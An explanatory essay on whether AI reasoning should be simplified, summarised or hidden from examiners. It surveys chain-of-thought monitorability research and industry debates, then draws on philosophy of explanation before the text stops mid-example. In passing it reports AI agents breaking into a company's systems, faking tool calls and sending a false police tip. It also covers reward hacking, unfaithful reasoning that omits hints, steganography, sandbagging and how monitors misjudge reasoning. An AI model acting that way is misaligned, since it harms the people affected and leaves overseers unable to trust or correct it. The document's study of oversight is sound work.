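# Should an AI System Be Required to Simplify or Hide Its Reasoning So That Examiners Can Follow It?

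## What is there to simplify, and who examines it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it answers. This text can run to tens of thousands of words and often contains failed guesses, repeated calculations and abandoned plans. Developers and outside researchers examine it, mostly with the help of other AI programs, to find out, for example, whether a system is cheating on a task or preparing to do something nobody asked for. They disagree about what form the text should take. A short, orderly text is easier to check, but it may no longer reflect how the model reached its answer.

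### How the text comes about

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) gives the step as

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

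where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ everything generated so far. A chain of thought comes about in the same way as any other output. By the time the model generates its answer, the chain is part of $y_{<t}$, so the probabilities for the answer depend on it.

Writing down partial results helps a model because a single pass through its network has a fixed depth. Some problems require a search, in which the next step and when to stop depend on what earlier steps found. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that one pass cannot carry out such a search in general, since the number of steps has no fixed limit. If the model writes down a partial result, the next pass can read it and continue from there. They cite a theoretical result that an idealised model can simulate any computation of $t(n)$ steps if it may generate $t(n)$ tokens on an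 input of length $n$.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes a model's chain of thought as working memory. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through the generated text, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. The chain of thought may still omit some of the relevant reasoning, and people may not understand what it includes. Some newer models can also do more without it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much larger set of tasks with no chain of thought.

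The habit of writing long chains comes largely from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model makes attempts and a score determines which of them become more likely in future. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the procedure in detail. The company had an early version, R1-Zero, attempt each question sixteen times. A simple rule gave points for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between the right markers. The training then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

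$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The score did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound, brief or readable. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to revisit earlier steps after phrases such as "Wait, wait", although DeepSeek-AI had given it no worked examples of that.

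Korbak and colleagues point out that this sort of training shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes the network's internal activations, only through its contribution to the answer. So the chain is working material, and the training gave the model no reason to make it presentable.

### Three kinds of branch

A branch is a line of reasoning that the model began, ran in parallel or could have taken. People who talk about cutting a record down to a single line may mean any of these, and what they would lose depends on which kind they cut.

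Backtracking can happen within a single chain of reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prints a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejects the pencil and the candle, and ends with a coffee bean. The sentence rejecting them is muddled, because it first calls them a good fit and then gives a reason why they aren't. A tidied version would probably repair that sentence, and an examiner would not know that the rejection was shaky.

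Parallel attempts are separate chains for the same question. *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (2025) describes two common ways of choosing between them. In self-consistency, the system takes the most frequent answer. In best-of-N, a scoring program ranks the attempts and the system takes the top one. *OPE* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that some systems instead merge the attempts into one new answer. Suppose that eleven of sixteen attempts at a sum end in 204 and the other five end in five different numbers. Under self-consistency, the user receives 204 and perhaps one of the eleven chains, but none of the chains contains the count that decided the answer. Self-consistency raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7% on the same competition.

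There are also alternatives that the model could have sampled but did not. Each token is a draw, so a prompt defines a whole distribution of possible chains, and any one chain is a sample from it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and answer yes or no to an interview. They ran each prompt 100 times and picked out eight on which the answers varied. On those eight, 46% of the runs on average ended in yes. An applicant who got a no on such a prompt could read a chain that argues steadily against them, while a rerun with the same résumé might well have argued the other way. (Since the researchers chose the prompts for their variability, other decisions may be more stable.)

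The full record of an answer includes the unedited chain of thought, with its dead ends, and any discarded parallel attempts. It cannot include alternatives the model could have written but didn't, so an examiner who wants to know about those has to run the model again. Macar and colleagues do this by cutting a chain at a chosen sentence and generating the rest many times to estimate how much that sentence mattered. They concede that nobody can map the whole distribution of possible chains.

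### Four ways of simplifying

"Simplify the reasoning" can mean at least four things:

- Plainer or briefer reasoning. The developer trains the model, or someone instructs it in the prompt, to reason in fewer words, in one language or in a set style.
- Keeping one branch. The developer saves the line that led to the answer and deletes the dead ends and the other attempts.
- Summarising afterwards. A program, usually another model, turns the finished chain into a shorter text, which the developer shows in its place.
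- Withholding. The developer shows the answer and keeps the chain back.

Only making the reasoning plainer or briefer changes how the model reaches its answer. In the formula above, an instruction is part of $x$ and training alters $\pi$, so both shift the probabilities of every later token, including those of the answer. Summarizing a finished chain, deleting a branch or withholding the text doesn't change how that run reached its answer. With parallel attempts, the vote or ranking helps produce the answer, but discarding the losing chains afterwards only affects what an examiner can see.

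DeepSeek-AI's own work includes a small example of training for plainness. R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought, which made it hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain that were in the target language. The text became more readable, but performance fell slightly, even though the reward did not measure mathematics or code. Korbak and colleagues expect similar effects from other kinds of pressure. A penalty on length might lead a model to skip important steps, and rewards for style or inoffensive wording might make the chain a worse guide to how the model reached its decision. They also acknowledge that training the chain directly could make models reason more safely, and they call for research on the trade-off.

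Within a single run, changing the reasoning is distinct from changing what people see of it, but the distinction becomes less clear over several rounds of training. If human raters see the chain of thought, their preferences can affect the reward for the next model. If the public sees it, Korbak and colleagues suggest, the developer may come under pressure to train the chain to look safe. For that reason, they make no recommendation on whether to show it to users.

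*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) orders the material an examiner might receive by its distance from the computation: internal activations, the raw chain, a processed version of the chain, and an explanation written for users. Each move away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary might drop hedges and self-corrections, which an examiner needs to judge how sure the model was, and might make the argument look more coherent than it was. The paper's experiments cover only activations and raw chains, so it has no measurements to support its argument about summaries.

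### The examiners

Automated monitors do most of the reading. A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads the chain along with other information and flags what looks suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or have someone look more closely. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists behaviours that such monitoring has already caught, including scheming and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test). It also warns that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning. The prose can be inelegant, as long as the revealing passage is in the text, in a form the monitor can interpret, and early enough for someone to act.

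Outside evaluators, by contrast, check the developer's own claims. Davies and Bearman want developers to give the raw, unsummarised chains to qualified third parties, meaning evaluators who work inside the companies, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. They argue that developers compute their scores for readability, faithfulness and detection on the chain itself, so nobody can reproduce a score without it. They would limit access to qualified parties because they accept that developers have legitimate grounds for caution. Competitors could train their own models on the text, and a chain sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Developers have already shared internal models and their raw chains under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

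A regulator needs to know whether a developer's safety claims hold. It will seldom want to read individual chains of reasoning, but to check those claims it needs either the same access or an evaluator that has it.

The person affected by a decision is in the weakest position to examine it. A rejected applicant wants a brief account of what counted against them, not forty pages of false starts. A short text can provide that if it is accurate. But Macar and colleagues observe that when models assess résumés, their chains of thought virtually never mention biases related to ethnicity or gender. If such a bias affected the decision, the applicant wouldn't learn of it from either a summary or the full chain. Finding it requires running the same résumé under different names and comparing the results, which applicants can't normally do.

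### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Arguments about simplification often slide between three properties of the text.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a chain of thought. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Their scale doesn't deduct points for length or wrong paths, so a chain full of dead ends may already be perfectly legible. Even a confused argument can score 4 if a reader can see what the confusion is. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer.

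Faithfulness is how far the text reflects the process that produced the answer. Li and colleagues set a strict test for a single step: the network's activations must encode its content, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output. Researchers cannot yet read a network's computation well enough to check this in full. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways of failing:

- The model settles the answer early and the chain supplies a justification after the fact.
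- The model needs the extra passes that come with writing, but the words don't correspond to what it computes in them.
- The text carries hidden content in its choice or order of words (steganography).

A chain of thought can be easy to read without being faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed this in 2025 by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a medical question asks which of four things raises cancer risk, and a hint points to fish, a wrong answer. The chain of thought contains a long argument for fish that any reader could follow, but it never mentions the hint. Unfaithful chains were on average considerably longer than faithful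 ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models date from early 2025, and Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, so harder tasks might make models write out more of their real reasoning.

The opposite case, reasoning that is faithful but hard to read, is difficult to prove. R1-Zero's mixture of Chinese and English is a plausible example. Performance fell slightly when DeepSeek-AI pushed the model towards one language, which is consistent with the mixed text having helped the model but doesn't show that each step meant what it appeared to mean. On the scale of Emmons and colleagues, a chain entirely in the wrong language scores 0 for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage once somebody translates it. Legibility depends partly on the reader, since someone who knows both languages would have little trouble without a translation.

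Monitorability is how well an examiner can predict some property, such as misbehaviour, from what they observe. It doesn't require complete faithfulness. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* recommends thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for keeping track of a long task than as the model's account of itself. Rough notes can reveal a plan even if they leave out half of the thinking behind it.

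However, monitorability also depends on the monitor, which can misjudge reasoning even when it has the complete text. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models a set of security analyses by another model, along with the original code, the raw chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 test cases, the jury put 42% of the analyses in the right category (correct, partly correct or incorrect). Labeling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. This was a small test of one jury on one kind of task. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted the model's claim that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. Two human reviewers rejected the claim because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not occur.

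## Why do some want simpler reasoning and others the full record?

Almost everyone in this dispute wants an examiner to be able to catch a system that misbehaves. They disagree about what the reasoning text has to be like for that to work, and some doubt that text is the right thing to look at. The views below don't belong to fixed camps. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that people on both sides of the September 2026 public argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

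### Make legibility a condition

Someone who can't follow a system's reasoning can check only what it did. *What is neuralese?*, a forum post from September 2026, argues that developers then lose their early warning of misbehavior and can detect it only as it happens.

This argument gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on an outside investigation, writes in *Astra is hard to monitor* that the agents had faked some of their tool calls, the commands a model sends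 to other software. He argues that they could much more easily have built a false story about the whole episode if they had also been able to plan at length without writing anything down.

At the start of September, The Information reported that Astra does some of its reasoning in repeated internal passes that produce no text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a non-profit for AI standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later said that the company had kept the technique within narrow limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI and now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, replied to Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might. He urged Pachocki to get an industrywide standard for monitorability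 set up, and warned that political will would not be enough, because "we need thoughtful technical specifications". Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wanted the leading companies to commit never to train a large model whose reasoning nobody can monitor. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, some people want a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance.

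In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue from accountability for a similar principle, that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. They open with incidents from that year, including one in which Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

By November, OpenAI's leaders were proposing similar conditions. On 22 November Pachocki called for common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, would partly define the limits. He gave no figure for the first limit and no date, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that the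 first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so directly comparing perplexity per token would put the two companies on different scales.

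These people all want the reasoning to stay in words that a person or a program can follow, but none of them asks a model to reason briefly or tidily. A chain with dozens of false starts could meet their condition. Pachocki's proposal doesn't even require words, since his example of a milestone is a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. In practice, a legibility condition like this mostly restricts how developers build models. It would affect the style of the reasoning only if a standard set a minimum readability score and developers trained their models to reach it.

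Where to set the condition is also a problem. *Astra is hard to monitor* rejects both banning every technique that reduces monitorability and adopting every technique that improves it, whatever the drawbacks. OpenAI promises in its safety report on Astra that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but the post criticises this promise as too vague for other companies to follow.

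### Leave the chain of thought alone

The best-known argument for leaving the chain of thought alone, from Korbak and colleagues, starts with the fact that developers reward answers for looking helpful and harmless. This makes answers a poor place to look for an intention that training has penalised the model for showing. The same was true of the reasoning of older models that people merely prompted to think step by step, because that reasoning was part of the output and came under the same pressure.

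Outcome-based training rewards the chain of thought only for its contribution to the answer, so the chain can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including a plan to misbehave. Models caught exploiting a flawed test have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the chain of thought to stay informative. The first is necessity. On hard enough tasks, the model needs the chain as working memory, and because it first learned from human writing, it tends to use words in their usual senses. The second is propensity, a tendency to write things out even when the model could manage without doing so. They consider propensity less dependable, since a model might suppress this tendency if it detects that someone is reading. Necessity is also limited because, even on a hard task, the incriminating part of the reasoning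 might not be the part the model needs to write down.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called it lucky that models reason in words people can read. Ten years earlier, researchers had expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers, so that people could judge them only by their behaviour. He also thinks researchers overstate how unfaithful chains of thought are, because they test models on questions easy enough to answer without one.

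In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum advised developers, all else equal, to "prefer not to train CoTs [chains of thought] to 'look nice'". The forum reasons that monitoring would fail if a system's stated thoughts diverged from its actions. It still wants developers to score their models for clarity and coherence, but without rewarding the models for those scores, and to consider giving up a small gain in capability that would make the chain of thought much harder to read.

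A developer who uses legibility scores only to choose between candidate models still selects for text that looks legible, though far more weakly than training on those scores would. Korbak and colleagues see a related risk in using a model's chain of thought to find and fix flaws in training tasks. Over many rounds of training, this might favour models whose chains of thought reveal less.

OpenAI has tried to avoid grading the chain of thought since its first reasoning model. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that if developers supervise only the results of a model's reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad objective in the reasoning itself. He also admits that this rule is getting harder to keep, because agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise many of those exchanges. Even if the rule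 is kept, it may not be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they grow more capable.

Some people worried about safety have favoured shaping a model's reasoning rather than leaving it alone. An online commenter on the paper by Korbak and colleagues recalls that a few years earlier the consensus among safety researchers favoured process supervision, which rewards a model for its individual reasoning steps. Another remembers that many people at OpenAI opposed it specifically to avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought. One attraction of process supervision is that it might let people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. Korbak and colleagues write that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if process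 supervision greatly improved a model's behaviour. They warn that a firm promise to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could block better safety measures, and the Frontier Model Forum shares this concern.

A proposal from December 2026 questions whether all pressure on the text is alike. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which for a chain $C$ and an output $Y$ has the general form

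$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read the chain. The reward requires no monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one, and they report better monitorability on the models they tried. If that holds up, "never reward the chain" is too broad a rule, and "never reward it for looking good" would be closer. But a chain can predict an output well and still omit its cause. In the résumé example, a chain that argues steadily against an applicant tells the reader that a no is coming, even if the applicant's name was what tipped the decision.

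### Reason freely, explain separately

A rejected applicant and an automated monitor need different texts, so one response is to produce both. The developer doesn't constrain how the model reasons and keeps the record of that reasoning for monitoring, while readers get a separate account written for them.

OpenAI released its first reasoning product, o1-preview, in September 2024 with the chain of thought hidden, and users of the o1 model saw a summary instead. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term. People will always want presentable text, and the summary is a less harmful place to provide it. A developer can train the summary to be clear, omit dangerous details and suit a layperson, without rewarding the reasoning model for writing differently.

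A separate account of the reasoning works best if a different model writes it. Korbak and colleagues warn that when one network produces both the reasoning and the output, training the output to please people can also change the reasoning, because the two share weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If a model learned to give applicants tactful explanations, its reasoning might become more tactful too. Even with two models, a message from one agent to another can be both an output and a step in the reasoning, and it isn't obvious which to treat it as.

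The more basic objection is that readers have to take the summary on trust. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an undated Asimov's Addendum newsletter post written when OpenAI's o3 was among the strongest models, criticizes the lack of tools for outsiders to check how faithfully summaries reflected the full chain of reasoning. It proposes selective access rather than full publication: businesses that use AI in critical work would get the full reasoning, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would be able to audit decisions in high-risk systems. Separating the summary from the full record can be a workable compromise if outsiders have this kind of access. Otherwise, the developer controls both, and nobody else can compare them.

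### Look past the text

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks the argument over the chain of thought focuses on the wrong thing. During the Astra dispute, he wrote that reading the chain of thought was always going to be too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety. He admired the work done to protect it, but did not want to make it a principle that the chain must stay legible to humans. He thinks strategies built on that principle will eventually fail, and that efforts to make models understandable should go far beyond the text.

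An OpenAI colleague who posts as roon agreed, while stressing that this was not the position of the company's alignment team. Roon argued that developers must keep models monitorable, but that the written reasoning is only one way to do so. In roon's view, every pass through the network is already reasoning that nobody can read, and models get noticeably better at it every few months, so neither a pruned chain nor a complete one shows the computation. Roon sees mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internal activity what it is computing, as the lasting solution, and predicted that within a year monitors based on it would be at least as good as those that read the chain.

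Several people who also want better tools for examining models' internals objected to the timing. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that a useful method shouldn't be broken early, with no replacement ready, just because it will eventually fail. Achiam answered that getting everyone to coordinate around something so brittle was a bad strategy. Shavit pointed to a body of research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far the method can be relied on. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability. Greenblatt doubted that strong interpretability would arrive within a year. He wrote that monitors of internals might overtake monitors of text in that time, but only because the text would have lost nearly all its value.

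*What is neuralese?* compares the choice to hiring someone for a high-stakes job. An employer could interview the candidate or wait for a research team that may one day decode intentions from brain scans. No employer would drop the interview today, and even with working scans a sensible one would want both. The comparison is slightly too favorable to text, since the chain of thought is supposed to be working notes, while an interview is a performance for the interviewer. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that officials and the public can read a chain of thought and be alarmed by it, whereas a pattern of activations would mean nothing to them without an expert to interpret it.

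The other alternative to reading a model's reasoning is to watch its behaviour, which has an advantage because harm in the world requires some action. This works less well when a model fails to do something, because an examiner who sees only actions can't easily tell whether the model is deliberately underperforming on a test or finds it hard. Pachocki hopes to combine the methods by training monitors that have access to both the chain of thought and the network's internals.

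### Why developers hide the reasoning from users

When OpenAI launched o1 on 12 September 2024, it said that a hidden chain of thought "presents a unique opportunity for monitoring models", assuming the text is faithful and legible. Asimov's Addendum quotes this statement and explains why OpenAI hid the chain from users. OpenAI feared that if users could see the chain, it would come under pressure to moderate the text during training, which would teach the model to leave bad thoughts out. But unmoderated text might contain unsafe material, which was another reason not to publish it.

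The remaining reason was competition. Rivals can use a model's written reasoning to train a cheaper one, a practice called distillation, and OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of doing this to build R1. Pachocki says that preventing distillation was a secondary reason and that monitorability was explicitly the bigger priority. Outsiders can't verify that ranking, because both motives led to the same product. Kahn notes that reasoning a model never writes down is also harder to copy, so a company concerned mainly about rivals would have one more reason, beyond hiding the text, to adopt designs that produce less written reasoning.

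Hiding the chain had drawbacks for users. Software developers who built on o1 paid for every token of its reasoning but at first did not receive even the summary. DeepSeek instead showed R1's full chain to everyone, which proved popular, partly because people could check how the model had reached a conclusion. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that users who see the reasoning can also report problems with it. But the Frontier Model Forum shares their worry about pressure to make the text look safe and, like them, declines to recommend disclosure.

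These arguments against publication have much less force against giving qualified third parties access, which is what Davies and Bearman want. The main justification for secrecy is that the developer leaves the chain of thought untrained, but nobody outside the company can see whether it does, which is another reason to give these evaluators access. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Anthropic has reported training on the chain of thought by accident, so even a developer with good intentions can get this wrong.

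### The factual questions

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much capability to give up for oversight. A good deal of it depends on facts:

- Does rewarding readable text make a model reason more openly, or does it teach the model what to leave out? A strict legibility standard is attractive in the first case and dangerous in the second.
- How much can models do without writing anything? The argument from necessity covers only tasks that are too hard to do internally. Korbak and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the most serious harms involve such tasks.
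- Will the text stay readable if nobody rewards readability? Korbak said in his talk that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, and that it was unclear how far this hampers monitoring.
- Can anyone reliably check a summary against the chain behind it? If not, a separate account may satisfy its readers without informing them.
- How soon will tools for reading internals work well enough to depend on? Roon and Greenblatt disagree about the next year, and much of the case for protecting the text rests on having no substitute.
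- How good does monitoring have to be? Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where it is cheap to have the model try again. On the other hand, a good score against a model that isn't trying to hide anything may say little about one that is.

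## Can a simplified account of reasoning be true?

An examiner who checks a summary against the chain of thought behind it needs to know what would count as a mismatch. Every summary leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't make one false. Philosophers have long worked on this problem, mostly with scientists and ordinary speakers in mind.

### How a conclusion came about, and what supports it

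In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a thinker actually arrives at a result (the context of discovery) from how the thinker presents and defends it (the context of justification). A chemist might think of a structure in a dream and then confirm it with measurements. The dream is part of the discovery, but it isn't evidence for the structure.

Someone who asks to see a system's reasoning might want a true history of how it reached its answer or a true statement of what supports the answer, and a text can provide one without the other. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) answered yes, arguing that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work even when they report the facts correctly. The usual paper presents its results as if the author had collected them without expectations, and considers what they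 mean only in the discussion section. In Medawar's view, real research starts with a guess, which determines which experiments the scientist runs and which observations seem relevant.

Medawar wanted papers to open with the discussion, and he wanted scientists to admit that their hypotheses come first, through thinking that nobody can trace. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, take his main target to be the rigid format, which leaves authors no room to discuss their thinking. Medawar was asking for a better short account, which is a much smaller demand than publishing a full record with every wrong guess.

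Whether an examiner needs a justification of a model's conclusion or a history of how the model reached it depends on the job. A mathematician checking a model's proof can ignore how the model found it, because that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Medawar noted that a single act of mind can supply both the discovery and the proof in deduction, but that the two are separate in experimental science. Most decisions about people resemble the experimental case. A bank can have good grounds for refusing a loan and still have refused it for a bad reason. An examiner looking for discrimination, or for a plan to cheat on a test, needs to know what actually led to the result, and even a sound justification won't show that.

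How a system reached an answer can also affect how far to trust its justification. If all sixteen attempts at a sum end in 204, that is better evidence for 204 than if only eleven do. A reader who can't do the sum has little else to go on, and a single clean derivation doesn't show how many attempts agreed.

People's reports of their own reasons have a similar weakness. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their choices and report plausible ones instead. A loan officer who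 cites unsteady income may be doing the same, so a tidy explanation from an AI system isn't uniquely suspect. But a bank can check the AI system's explanation by running the system again on the same application with a different postcode, which it can't do with an officer who remembers the first application.

### Omission and distortion

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) mentions that philosophers of science sometimes distinguish abstraction, which omits features of the thing described, from idealization, which misrepresents them. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) illustrates idealization with the map of the London Underground, which omits a lot of detail but also shows twisting tunnels as straight.

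The distinction between omission and distortion also applies when a program tidies a chain of thought. Deleting a dead end is an omission, but repairing the muddled sentence in the coffee-bean riddle distorts the record, because the model never wrote the clean version. Merging several attempts into one continuous argument also distorts the record when none of the attempts contained that argument.

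Omission can mislead, because readers draw conclusions from what a text leaves out. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Conversation, he observed, is usually a joint effort in which each person expects the other to be as informative as the purpose requires. Listeners use this expectation to work out things the speaker never said. In one of his examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one wants to visit a friend. He asks where the friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than he needs, so he concludes that the other person doesn't know which town. Grice called this kind of inference an implicature. What a speaker says can be true while the implicature is false, as it would be here if the other traveller did know the town.

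By the same reasoning, a short explanation implies that the speaker has left out nothing relevant. Grice distinguished several ways of giving less than the listener needs, and they differ in how much harm they do:

- A speaker can quietly say too little, which is liable to mislead.
- A speaker can openly decline to cooperate, as in "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." The listener then knows that something is missing.
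- A speaker can make the gap so obvious that the listener is meant to notice it. Grice's example is a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance.

Openly hiding the chain of thought can mislead users less than labeling a partial summary "the model's reasoning". Users know when a developer has openly declined to share the reasoning, but the label implies that the summary is complete. The developer can cancel that implication with a few words, such as "the main reason" or "other attempts disagreed". Without them, readers probably won't notice the gap, because they would need to know what a complete account would contain.

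Grice's theory applies more naturally to summaries than to chains of thought. A summary is written for a reader, who can reasonably expect it to meet their needs. A chain of thought is working text that the model produces on the way to an answer, so an omission from it implies nothing. An examiner who treats the chain as a candid account addressed to them will read too much into it.

### When a falsehood helps

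In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that science needs "felicitous falsehoods", models that scientists know are untrue and don't plan to replace with true ones. Her standard example is the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but she thinks the model improves our understanding of real gases because it highlights some of their features and leaves out others that don't matter to the inquiry.

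The mathematics shows what setting something aside involves. A more accurate law for $n$ moles of gas at pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ has the form

$$PV = nRT\left(1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\,\frac{n^2}{V^2} + \dots\right)$$

where $R$ is a constant and $B$, $C$ and the later coefficients describe how the molecules affect one another. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, drops everything after the 1. In a thin gas $n/V$ is small, so putting the missing terms back hardly changes the result. At high pressure it changes a great deal, and the simple law gives wrong predictions. As Sullivan points out, the simplification also teaches something the longer formula hides, namely that interactions between molecules don't matter much in a thin gas.

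Other philosophers reply that the false part of such a model is only a convenience, and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. Both sides can accept that a simplification works for some questions and fails for others, and this point matters more for simplified reasoning than their dispute does. Sullivan's example of a failure is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the national health institute treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. The institute later dropped the 5 km limit because it made farms seem responsible for too much of the pollution.

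In the article *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) adds that theories containing felicitous falsehoods still have testable consequences, so evidence can count against them. A summary of a chain of thought doesn't automatically meet that condition. Someone has to derive a prediction from it, for example that an applicant with a steadier income would get the loan, and test it on the system.

Fleisher carries the defence over to explainable AI, a field that builds simple models to explain complicated ones. One older method, LIME, takes a loan application and changes details such as the salary or the debt many times over. It asks the original system to decide each altered version and then fits a simple weighted sum to the decisions. Critics object that the simple model works quite differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it, so it can offer only a rationalisation. Fleisher replies that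 the ideal gas law has both of these faults as well, and people still learn from it. He names three things that useful idealizations do:

- They make a model simple enough to grasp.
- They flag what doesn't matter, often by setting it to a value that is obviously false, such as zero.
- They isolate the one pattern the reader cares about from many others that are also real.

He doesn't think this excuses a false reason. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, he writes, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision". An explanation may simplify how the system weighed income, but it can't name income if something else was responsible.

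Sullivan objects that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth. Many people who receive explanations from AI systems know little about how those systems work, so an idealization that would inform an engineer can mislead an applicant. Fleisher's own account of flagging depends on a competent user who recognises that a flagrant falsehood is false, but a tidy paragraph about a loan contains no flagrant falsehood. Sullivan therefore adds a final stage to her method for judging explanations. Researchers find out whether users understand an explanation's purpose and limits, and it can fail at this stage even if it has passed every technical check.

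### One loan, ten attempts

An invented case makes it possible to count what a simplification leaves out. Suppose a bank's AI system makes ten separate attempts at one loan application and adopts the most frequent outcome:

- Four attempts refuse and cite unsteady income.
- Two refuse and cite the applicant's postcode.
- Three approve the loan.
- One asks for more documents.

Refusal wins with six, and the applicant receives a notice that reads "refused: unsteady income".

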